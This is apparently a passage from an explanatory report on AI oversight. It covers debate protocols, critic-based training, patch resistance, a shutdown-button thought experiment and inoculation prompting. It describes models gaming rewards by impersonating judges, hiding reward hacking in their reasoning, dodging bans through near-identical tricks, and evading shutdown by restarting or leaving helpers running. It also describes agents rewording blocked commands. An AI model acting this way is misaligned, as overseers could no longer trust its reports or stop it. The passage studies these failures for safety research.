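9. How would developers remove the term's effects? The company can switch its reviewer off in a minute, but what a model has learned from a reward stays in its weights. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update in about a day because it still had the previous version, so the company should keep the old agent until it has watched the new one in real use.

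## Adding rules to an oversight scheme, as debate did

Oversight schemes can grow one fix at a time, as side-effect penalties did. Debate, one of the seven techniques in Dung and Mai's table, is a useful case because its developers recorded which failure led to each new rule.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training pushes both systems towards whatever wins. The hope is that honesty wins, because a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

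The judge doesn't need to understand the whole subject, because the debaters narrow their dispute. Suppose one debater defends a calculation of 1,000 steps. The other says which half contains a mistake, then which half of that half, and after about ten choices they disagree over a single step that the judge can check. In the mathematical version in *AI safety via debate*, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, the class whose answers are quick to check.

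### Physics debates between people

In late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role. *Writeup* describes debates about short, tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

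Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject, and the judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

The team therefore imposed a structure. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four claims and objects to the other's claims. The debaters then choose one disputed claim, and the next round covers only that claim. The judge decides the whole debate on the final round, so debaters no longer gain by changing the subject.

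But each argument had to fit into 250 characters, too few to define terms. In one debate, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack.

*Cross-examination* was the answer to this. A debater can question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't adjust its answer accordingly. Suppose a debater says there are five primes up to 10: three no higher than 5, and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the only prime in that range is 7. The honest debater can ask the copy which meaning it intended, and then knows which mistake to attack.

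This rule created new problems. Human debaters can't be copied, so they had to go back and replay rounds in good faith, or work in teams with a partner who left the room. In the team version, a debater who suspects that an opponent has changed their story can issue a challenge, and wins if a teammate can tell the opponent's answer from the absent partner's. A reader pointed out that a team expecting to lose could challenge anyway, because a guess is right half the time.

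Barnes and colleagues also worried about training AI systems this way. Each debater would benefit from being unpredictable to its opponent, a copy of itself, while staying consistent with its own saved copies. The researchers think this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own, so training might never settle.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* lists more failures and the rules they added in response. The drawbacks in the last column mostly follow from the rules themselves.

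| Failure | Rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim is true but together they mislead | Also debate which answer the claims support | An extra question in every round |
| It is unclear what makes a claim "true" | Debate which of two answers is better | Debaters may need to offer rival answers |
| A debater returns to the same question for ever | Charge points for choosing the next topic | Someone has to set the price |
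| Counting wins rewards overconfidence | Score the debaters' probabilities | The judge needs very precise probabilities |
| The answer to one question depends on another | State each answer given the earlier ones | Debaters have to keep track of them all |

The endless loop was possible only because an earlier rule let debaters choose what to discuss next. The scoring rule has a clearer benefit. Suppose a claim is 98 per cent likely to be true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. If the judge picks whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. If each debater's score is instead the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, exaggerating gains 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, so honesty scores higher on average.

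### A mistake that neither debater can find

By the end of 2020 the team had found a problem these rules couldn't fix. Barnes and Christiano call it *obfuscated arguments* and illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long.

Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it isn't. Any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so the debater splits that interval into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false, but neither knows which. The honest debater therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right one to dispute.

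The honest debater can explain the quick test and prove that it works. But that argument is also long, and the dishonest debater can reply that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, each facing an objection that nobody can tie to a specific step.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this type. They were more worried about the physics debates because, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one for every question they had been studying.

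A debater can defend any false claim F by choosing a statement A that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, then claiming both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, and neither debater knows which. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater can give the same answers every time. Scoring probabilities doesn't help much either. The honest debater can say that each claim is 99.9 per cent likely, but then the judge has to tell 99.9 per cent from 100. Even in honest arguments about physics, the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to favour the right side. Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

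A rule against long arguments would also exclude honest ones. One honest argument had about 30 claims before it was half written out. The judge could check more steps, but would have to check 900 claims out of 1,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding one false claim among them. Barnes and Christiano point out that with that much effort available, the debaters could simply write out their whole arguments for a checker to read.

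Most of the earlier rules had helped honest debaters show the judge a flaw they had already located. These rules couldn't help debaters who didn't know where the flaw was, so adding more like them was unlikely to work.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by limiting which questions debate has to handle. One debater writes out the entire argument, the other picks a step, and the judge checks only that step. This assumes that the full argument is short enough for an AI system to write, that a person could check each step, and that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

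Under those assumptions, the honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

This constant can still be large. Some steps are matters of opinion, such as whether a study of caffeine and learning has a serious flaw. The debater might estimate that three-quarters of people would say it does, and if the opponent disputes that, the judge asks a sample of people. The sample size depends on K, which measures how far small errors in such estimates can shift the conclusion. Even at K = 1, the formula in the published protocol gives a sample of about 20 million people. A tighter proof could presumably reduce that a lot.

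Obfuscated arguments remain one of the redesign's open questions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this matters because an AI system's reasoning can be short even when the version a person could check is too long to write. For a large software change, the coding debater would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer every plausible objection in advance.

### Making the other side find the mistake

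Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to breaking arguments into parts but change what each side has to find. A *prover* divides a claim into smaller claims. An *estimator* says how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without looking for the flaw. The prover must then pick one of those probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low.

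Take the large number again, with ten ranges instead of 1,000. The estimator knows that exactly one range contains a factor, so it gives each range a 90 per cent chance of having none, and no chance that all ten have none. In a simplified version with one round, a prover who says "too low" earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if the chosen range has no factor, and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 if it has one. For a prover who picks at random, the average is

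0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

A dishonest prover therefore gains nothing from hiding a mistake that it can't find either.

An honest prover can win only if it can answer every question it raises and its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, when each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of studies say that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has ρ = 10.

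The main theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. A prover that is always wrong earns close to zero against a good enough estimator. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the guaranteed reward is only 1/4,096, which would be a very faint signal to train on. The bound on the estimator's work also grows fast, because it includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. That factor is 128 for two claims and about 10.7 billion for ten, so a real debate would need to divide arguments into very few parts.

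The protocol also rejects correct arguments that are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because an honest estimator can still defeat a wrong argument, stable or not. In an engineer's terms, they accept more false actions to get fewer missed ones.

This redesign makes the prover show that the opponent's doubts are misplaced, whereas the original scheme trusted an argument if the opponent couldn't find a flaw in it. The redesign is still difficult to get right. The July 2026 version discloses that an earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected the error.

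There is little practical evidence. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first end-to-end test with trained language models, using long-document tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but in the subtitle they still describe the work as a study of "incentive misalignment".

### Whether debate needs two debaters

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove a debater instead of adding a rule. They argue that it may be unrealistic to assume two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful. In their scheme, a single prover answers the judge's questions, and the judge spot-checks the human judgements the answer depends on.

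One version works if the conclusion would still hold with a small fraction of the judgements wrong. If that fraction is 1 per cent, the judge needs to check on the order of 100 judgements, however many there are in total. This requirement resembles the stability condition, so a similar kind of robustness helps with or without a second debater. But the prover's task has to be a precisely specified computation, which rules out a physicist's hunch.

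One argument for keeping two debaters is that the judge has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a computation with s elementary steps, log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate are enough, or about 23 bits for a million steps. However, the proof assumes all-powerful debaters who can always find the false step. Real debaters can't, which is why obfuscated arguments are a problem.

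### What a critic adds, and what rebuttals add

In 2022 experiments, debates about reading passages didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. By 2024, debate had helped in some studies, mostly when the debaters could see information that the judge couldn't. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to show that training models to debate could make a judge more accurate.

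In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with simpler schemes on logic, maths and programming problems. One model proposed a solution and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In debate, a critic commented on the solution and both sides could then reply. In the adviser version, the proposer alone explained its solution over several turns.

The judges' score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and identifying wrong ones. If 60.8 per cent of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything is 60.8 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

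| Task, stronger and weaker model | Problems | Solution alone | Adviser | One critique | Critique and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 120 | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 119 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths, Qwen 122B and 35B | 738 | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, gpt-oss 120B and 20B | 721 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
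| Maths, Qwen 35B and 4B | 745 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code, Qwen 122B and 35B | 976 | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss 120B and 20B | 975 | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen 35B and 4B | 988 | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Full debate beat the adviser on plain accuracy by about 11 percentage points on both logic tests, by 7.6 points on code with the larger Qwen pair, and by 2.5 and 5 points on two of the maths tests. The other three differences could be due to chance.

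The critique alone accounts for nearly all the benefit. Adding rebuttals changed the score by between −0.05 and +0.02, with an average slightly below zero. The measured benefit also depends on the baseline. In the gpt-oss maths test, debate beat the adviser by 0.064, but a judge who saw only the solution did just as well as one who saw the debate, because the adviser's extra explanations had made the judge worse.

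Critics can also mislead the judge. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of the gap arises because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect judges often accept the critic's view without checking it.

Julian Michael, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that these critics were free to agree with the solution. He thought this made the scheme a more elaborate grader rather than the adversarial contest that debate is supposed to be.

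### Training against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the adversarial version in training, as Irving and colleagues had proposed. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the simple scheme, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, it also saw a critique from a second copy of the model in training, whose reward rose as the solution's fell. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solution's reward was the share of votes in its favour.

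With the simple scheme, the solver learned to fool the judge by writing comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 60 per cent of the way through training, it did so almost every time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
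| Correct answers (the ceiling) | 77.3% |

A gain of 2.1 points is small. Staying near the peak matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Debate also needed a word limit on critiques. Without one, the critic learned to win with long critiques, whether or not the solution was right, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented that but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, the critic nitpicked the wording of problems, and at 150 words it used bold type and emphatic language. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because attacking them earned more reward.

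A rebuttal from the solver gave no advantage with the normal judge, but it helped when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length. Extra rounds may therefore be worth adding when the judge can't work out the answer alone.

### Which parts have earned their place

The critic was worth adding, at least in training on problems like these. Kenton and colleagues also tried two alternatives without a critic. One showed the judge two solutions at once, and the other made the solver number its steps. Both did worse than the simple scheme. However, debate took longer to reach its peak and made the training software more complicated.

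Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, defend the critic's bad behaviour. They argue that the critic may even lie, as long as the solver improves, because developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They also suspect that a model trained hard enough against any fixed judge will learn to exploit it unless something else in training prevents that. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers the simple scheme because it has fewer parts, but it is less reassuring about the word limit, which they admit may also keep out substantive criticism.

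The evidence for the other rules is much weaker. Kenton and colleagues got their result without cross-examination, charges for choosing a topic or scored probabilities. But their problems had a single correct answer, whereas the OpenAI team had added those rules for arguments whose outcome could depend on the meaning of a word. Neither 2026 experiment used human judges. The rules may still help with harder questions, but anyone who wants to add them should have to show that they do.

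A permanent critic would probably do little good for the company in the reviewer example. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critiques reduced approvals of wrong solutions but not rejections of right ones. A critic would therefore help with the one harmful action a day that the reviewer misses, not the 1,000 false stops, and it would have to read a million actions to find that one. It would make more sense to use the critic only while training the agent, where it might reduce the 10 harmful actions themselves.

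## Telling necessary complexity from a misread problem

Debate and side-effect penalties both gained a new rule for almost every failure. Either the problem has that many parts and the researchers were working through them, or they had misread it and each rule blocked only one result of the mistake. An assessor who guesses wrong may throw out rules a scheme needs, or keep rules that will never be enough.

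### The nearest unblocked strategy

The usual argument that patches point to a misread problem starts with how an AI system searches for plans. If its designers forbid the highest-scoring plan because they dislike it, the system moves on to the best plan still allowed, which is often nearly the same. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, names the problem after this second plan.

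Suppose the coding agent has five ways to deal with a failing test:

| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Delete the test | 1.00 |
| Mark the test as one to skip | 0.99 |
| Rewrite the test so that it always passes | 0.98 |
| End the program before the test runs | 0.97 |
| Repair the code | 0.50 |

If the company forbids deletion, the agent skips the test instead and loses only 0.01. Honest repair becomes the best option after four bans, and each ban looks like a success until someone notices the next trick. A more capable agent may then find a fifth trick that wasn't in the table.

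According to Arbital, a system will replace a banned option with a near-copy, and its designers will have to keep patching it, under three conditions: the system searches for whatever achieves its goal, it has too many options for anyone to list, and the designers can't define exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares, so a ban on the centre square leaves no near-copy of it. Chess has far too many positions to list, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning.

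The article's preferred remedy is to list what a system may do instead of what it may not. If the agent could change only source code, not tests, three of the four tricks would be impossible. It could still end the program early, because that trick is done in the source code. The restriction would also prevent the agent from updating a test that was out of date.

### The shutdown button, patch by patch

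Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem patch-resistant if simple fixes tend to make it reappear somewhere else. One of its examples is an AI system that should shut down when someone presses a button.

1. The designers write a shutdown function into the code. Once the system can change its own code, it deletes the function, because it can achieve more of its goal by running than by stopping.
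2. The designers subtract a million points if the system deletes the function or keeps it from working. The system now allows the shutdown, but first writes a program that will restart it.
3. The designers subtract a million points if the system runs again after a shutdown. The system sets up a separate program to carry on its work, then shuts down as required.

Invented scores show why the penalties don't help:

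| Plan | No penalty | Penalty for blocking shutdown | Penalty for restarting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the function | 100 | −999,900 | −999,900 |
| Shut down, then restart | 99 | 99 | −999,901 |
| Shut down, leaving a helper at work | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Shut down and stop work | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of a billion points would make no difference, because the highest-scoring plan never incurs it. The three unwanted plans all score well because the work continues, and a system with almost any goal has the same reason to avoid stopping. The designers penalised particular plans but left the 98-point gap between continuing and stopping. They could remove the gap by giving the system the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. The system would then have no reason to resist, but it would also have no reason to repair a broken button, so a better diagnosis doesn't guarantee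 an easy solution.

The series is a thought experiment about a system that chooses plans purely by score. In a comment on the Arbital article about unblocked strategies, Paul, probably Paul Christiano, objects that such a design "looks totally doomed" and that sensible developers won't build it. The article's author replies that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options anyway. They disagree about what developers will build, but on either view adding another penalty is a poor response to this kind of failure.

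### Learning what the patches were for

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that a system could learn from its patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and gets a new ban each time. The robot could work out what the bans have in common and stop breaking vases, rather than follow each ban to the letter. It has to generalise anyway, because even the first ban covers white vases in every room and every light. Armstrong hoped that enough patches would let a system infer restrictions that nobody had written down, such as not imprisoning small children. The worry was that the system might learn to manipulate the people who issue the patches.

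Language models have made the vase part much easier, because they learn ordinary concepts from human writing. But a model that understands a ban may still break it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training four models on coding tasks they could pass by cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The instructions ranged from requesting the cheats to forbidding them. Bans delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised it. One model could identify the tricks as hacks, but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

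Bans can fail without such training too. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played puzzle games that offered ways to cheat, and some cheating continued even when the instructions explicitly forbade it. Armstrong's idea is therefore more promising when a system misunderstands what people want than when it understands but has a reason to do something else.

### Essential and accidental complexity

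Repeated failures can also mean a scheme is too simple. The Arbital article on patch resistance describes a hypothetical AI system that tries to make people smile, because smiling usually goes with happiness. When it proposes pinning people's lips into a smile, the designers change the goal to the brain states behind smiling. It then suggests heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes altering people's genes so their brains make opiates. They ask for events that naturally cause happiness, and it proposes putting everyone in a simulation.

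On this account, people value many things that don't follow from one another. If a good outcome depends on 30 separate considerations and the goal covers 5, a powerful search will find plans that do well on those 5 and badly on the rest. Adding a sixth helps but leaves 24 uncovered. Here the designers are wrong to expect a short rule to work. They may need a far more detailed goal, perhaps one learned from people instead of written by hand.

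Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, distinguished two sources of difficulty in software. *Essential* complexity belongs to the problem. A payroll program has to deal with tax law, and no programming language will make tax law simpler. *Accidental* complexity comes from how people represent and build the solution, and much of the past progress in programming came from removing it.

Arbital also describes an example of accidental complexity from early AI research. A burglar alarm usually means a burglar, but an earthquake can set it off too. Researchers working with logical rules had to add an exception for the earthquake, then more exceptions for other causes. With a *causal model*, which records what causes what and how often, nobody has to write these exceptions because they follow from the model. Suppose a burglar and an earthquake each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring on a given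 night, and either always triggers the alarm. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a burglar is about 50 per cent. If the owner then learns of an earthquake, the chance of a burglar falls back to 0.1 per cent.

The saving grows with the number of causes. Ten possible causes can combine in 1,024 ways, and a rule writer might need to consider each one. A causal model in which the causes act separately needs 20 numbers, because it records only how often each cause occurs and how often it triggers the alarm.

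In the reviewer example, the difference between a routine deletion and a disastrous one is essential complexity that the reviewer has to account for. But if the company writes an exception for every routine script because the reviewer can't see what the user asked for, those exceptions are accidental complexity. The company could even remove some essential complexity by changing the job, for instance by keeping the agent out of customer databases. Complexity may also address a need that never existed. The plates at Fermi 1 guarded against an event that later analysis judged impossible.

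Brooks also pointed out that removing accidental complexity has a limit. If it makes up a fraction a of the work, removing all of it shrinks the work by a factor of 1/(1 − a). A scheme that is half accidental can shrink by half, but a tenfold reduction is possible only if at least nine-tenths of it is accidental.

### What the epicycles show

People who think a theory has too many patches often compare it to Ptolemy's astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, each planet moves round a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre follows a larger circle around a point near the Earth. This explains why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. According to the popular story, astronomers kept adding epicycles to fix errors until Copernicus put the Sun in the middle and got rid of them. In the 1960s the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* stated that each planet had 40 to 60 epicycles by the thirteenth century.

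The historian Owen Gingerich disputed this. He recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, which European astronomers used for centuries, and found that they came from essentially Ptolemy's original scheme, with one epicycle for each planet. Copernicus also needed many circles, 34 in an early sketch of his Sun-centred system, partly because he replaced one of Ptolemy's devices for varying a planet's speed with extra small circles. Those circles became unnecessary only when Kepler replaced them with ellipses in the early seventeenth century.

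Counting circles in 1543 would therefore have been a poor way to choose between the two systems. A better clue was that in Ptolemy's system, one of each planet's two circles turned in step with the Sun, although nothing in the theory required it. Copernicus explained this coincidence for all five planets by the Earth's yearly orbit around the Sun. An assessor should likewise pay less attention to how many parts a scheme has than to whether they share an unexplained feature.

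### Inoculation prompting

In recent work on reward hacking, a new diagnosis of the problem replaced some of the machinery. Developers usually respond to hacking by improving the tests, adding monitors or forbidding the tricks. These measures are hard to get perfect, and the damage from hacking can spread beyond the tests. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour may start to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

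In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in coding environments taken from the company's real training. The models learned to hack, then also cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage safety research. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Anthropic team's attempt to fix this. Further safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained when the models worked as agents.

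Another remedy was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable. This reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic began using the technique to train Claude. The diagnosis is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with being a bad character, so training a model to cheat pushes it towards that character unless it is told that cheating is acceptable.

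Two papers from October 2025 had introduced the technique, *inoculation prompting*, in simpler training where models copy example answers. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, and leave it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

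In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on programs that passed the visible test by cheating. Two of the four instructions they used made the model better at writing correct programs than it had been before training. They present the technique as an alternative to better oversight, which can be expensive or infeasible.

Later studies mostly support the effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent in three models. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its own attempts. Their 103 coding problems had incorrect tests, which a model could pass by cheating. On an average of ten misalignment measures, the inoculated models scored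 about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

However, Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found no clear benefit. On two of their tests, misalignment was highest in models trained with inoculation instructions. They trained only one model for each instruction and later came to think one of their training settings had reduced misalignment generally, so this result is weak evidence against the technique.

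### A remedy that works better than its explanation

Inoculation prompting also has its own failures. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on examples that gave it a hidden Hitler persona, which appeared when a question used a particular format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31 per cent of answers to questions in that format. After inoculation, it rarely did so by default, but the figure rose to almost 100 per cent when the testers restored the training instruction. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in many cases.

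Those models had copied answers written by others. In another experiment, models trained on their own answers gave misaligned replies 11.6 per cent of the time under the training instruction, compared with 21.6 per cent for models trained on another model's answers. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, so the problem may be milder in Anthropic's real training.

The explanation of why the instruction works has changed too. In a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the work by Wichers and colleagues, a project member says the original theory was that the instruction makes cheating a form of obedience, so the model stays obedient. The commenter now thinks the instruction works by prompting the model to behave worse than the training examples, so that training doesn't strengthen a cheating character. In four of five cases, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions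 that produced more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth case, the instructions still worked even though none of them produced any cheating before training.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that part of the effect may arise because the model ties whatever it learns to the exact training instruction, so that removing the instruction suppresses good and bad behaviour alike. In one of their seven setups, even telling the model that it was a chess player reduced misalignment. Rewording the instruction thousands of times to break this tie often restored the wanted behaviour, but usually brought back some of the unwanted behaviour as well. The tie can't explain the whole effect, because *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that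 instructions describing the bad behaviour protected better than placebo instructions.

Jose and Stastny tested the diagnosis more directly. If the link between cheating and bad character causes the trouble, changing the model's view of cheating beforehand should also help. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke well of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents changed what the model said without breaking the underlying link. This is plausible, but it also allows them to keep the diagnosis even though its prediction failed.

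Inoculation doesn't necessarily stop the hacking either. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models still cheated on the tests, so developers would still have to repair the tests. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that the technique rarely taught models to correct a user's false claim, which takes more than suppressing agreement. With the new diagnosis, one line of text achieved something that more safety training didn't, but the rest of the machinery is still necessary.

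### Four signs to look for

Four questions can help an assessor decide whether a growing scheme rests on a misread problem. The answers below are judgements, and those for the shutdown button come from a story written to make a point.

| Case | Does the same failure return in new forms? | Do patches need patches? | Does the rate of new failures fall? | Would one simpler account have predicted them all? |
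|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown button | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Side-effect penalties | Yes | Yes | Not clearly | Mostly |
| Debate's rules | Partly | Yes | Not by 2020 | No |
| Ptolemy's epicycles | No | No | Few patches to count | Yes, for the link with the Sun |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes, after certain cues | Yes | Too early to say | Partly |

**Does the same failure return in new forms?** In the shutdown button example, the work always continues by some other route. But the answer depends on how broadly someone describes the failure. "The dishonest debater wins" covers every problem debate has had, but dodging a question and hiding a flaw that nobody can find need different remedies. A determined opponent can also make a failure recur even when engineers understand the problem, as spammers do when they keep finding ways past filters.

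**Do patches need patches?** This question is about failures that exist only because of an earlier repair. The restart trick doesn't count, because it was available before the first penalty. Debate's endless loop does, because an earlier rule had made it possible. If each patch needs r further patches on average, one original patch leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

That is 2 patches when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. When r reaches 1, the expected total grows without limit. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval wargame, seems to have pushed a tournament past that point in the early 1980s. The organisers changed the rules to stop one of its tactics, and Lenat wrote that the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One new design was a damaged ship that sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

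Even so, a high r shows only that the repairs are burdensome. It doesn't show that a simpler scheme exists or that the original part wasn't worth having.

**With ordinary faults, the rate of new failures should fall** as engineers fix them. Suppose a program has 20 faults, each with a 10 per cent chance of appearing in any week, and engineers fix each one when they see it. They can expect 2 new faults in the first week, about 0.8 in the tenth and 0.3 in the twentieth. The rate may not fall this way in a system that searches for loopholes. The coding agent that cheats on tests reveals exactly one new trick after each ban until none remain, so engineers can't tell from the steady rate whether four tricks remain or four thousand.

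A falling failure rate can also mislead. The models that hid their cheating under a ban would have looked better to anyone who monitored only their reasoning. Failures may also pause until the system becomes more capable, so the company should start a new count whenever it upgrades the agent.

The most useful question is whether one simpler account would have predicted all the failures, because a good answer suggests what to change. For side-effect penalties, one candidate is that the penalty counts any change, while people object only to changes they don't want. That would explain why one agent took someone's sushi off a conveyor belt and another put a vase back where it would break. But the remedy is to tell the agent what people want, which is harder than choosing a better baseline, so a simple account of the failures can lead to a more complicated scheme.

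An explanation should also predict something nobody has checked yet, because it is easy to invent one that fits known failures. Suppose a company finds that its agent rewords blocked commands, splits them into pieces and hides them in scripts, and writes a rule against each. Someone suggests that the agent's training rewarded only finished jobs, so it got no reward for reporting a block. If so, the agent should also use workarounds that no rule mentions, such as asking another agent to run the command, and the company can search its logs for that. It can also retrain a copy of the agent with a reward for reporting blocks and see whether all the workarounds become rarer together.

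## Testing a scheme with parts removed, and deciding what to keep

By now the company may have several safeguards around its coding agent, each with a reasonable argument behind it, but it can't tell from the arguments alone how much each safeguard contributes. It can learn more by running the system with different combinations of parts removed, and with parts deliberately broken.

### Removing or adding one part at a time

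An ablation is a controlled experiment, so everything except the removed part has to stay the same. Otherwise, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, a complex method may appear to work for the wrong reason.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested a scheme with several parts. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned from web text. The researchers instead changed the web text itself, one step at a time, for a small model with 1.7 billion weights. They then trained each version on ordinary maths problems, which tends to erode safety training, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

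| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus unsafe text, rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus tags marking harmful passages | about 8% |

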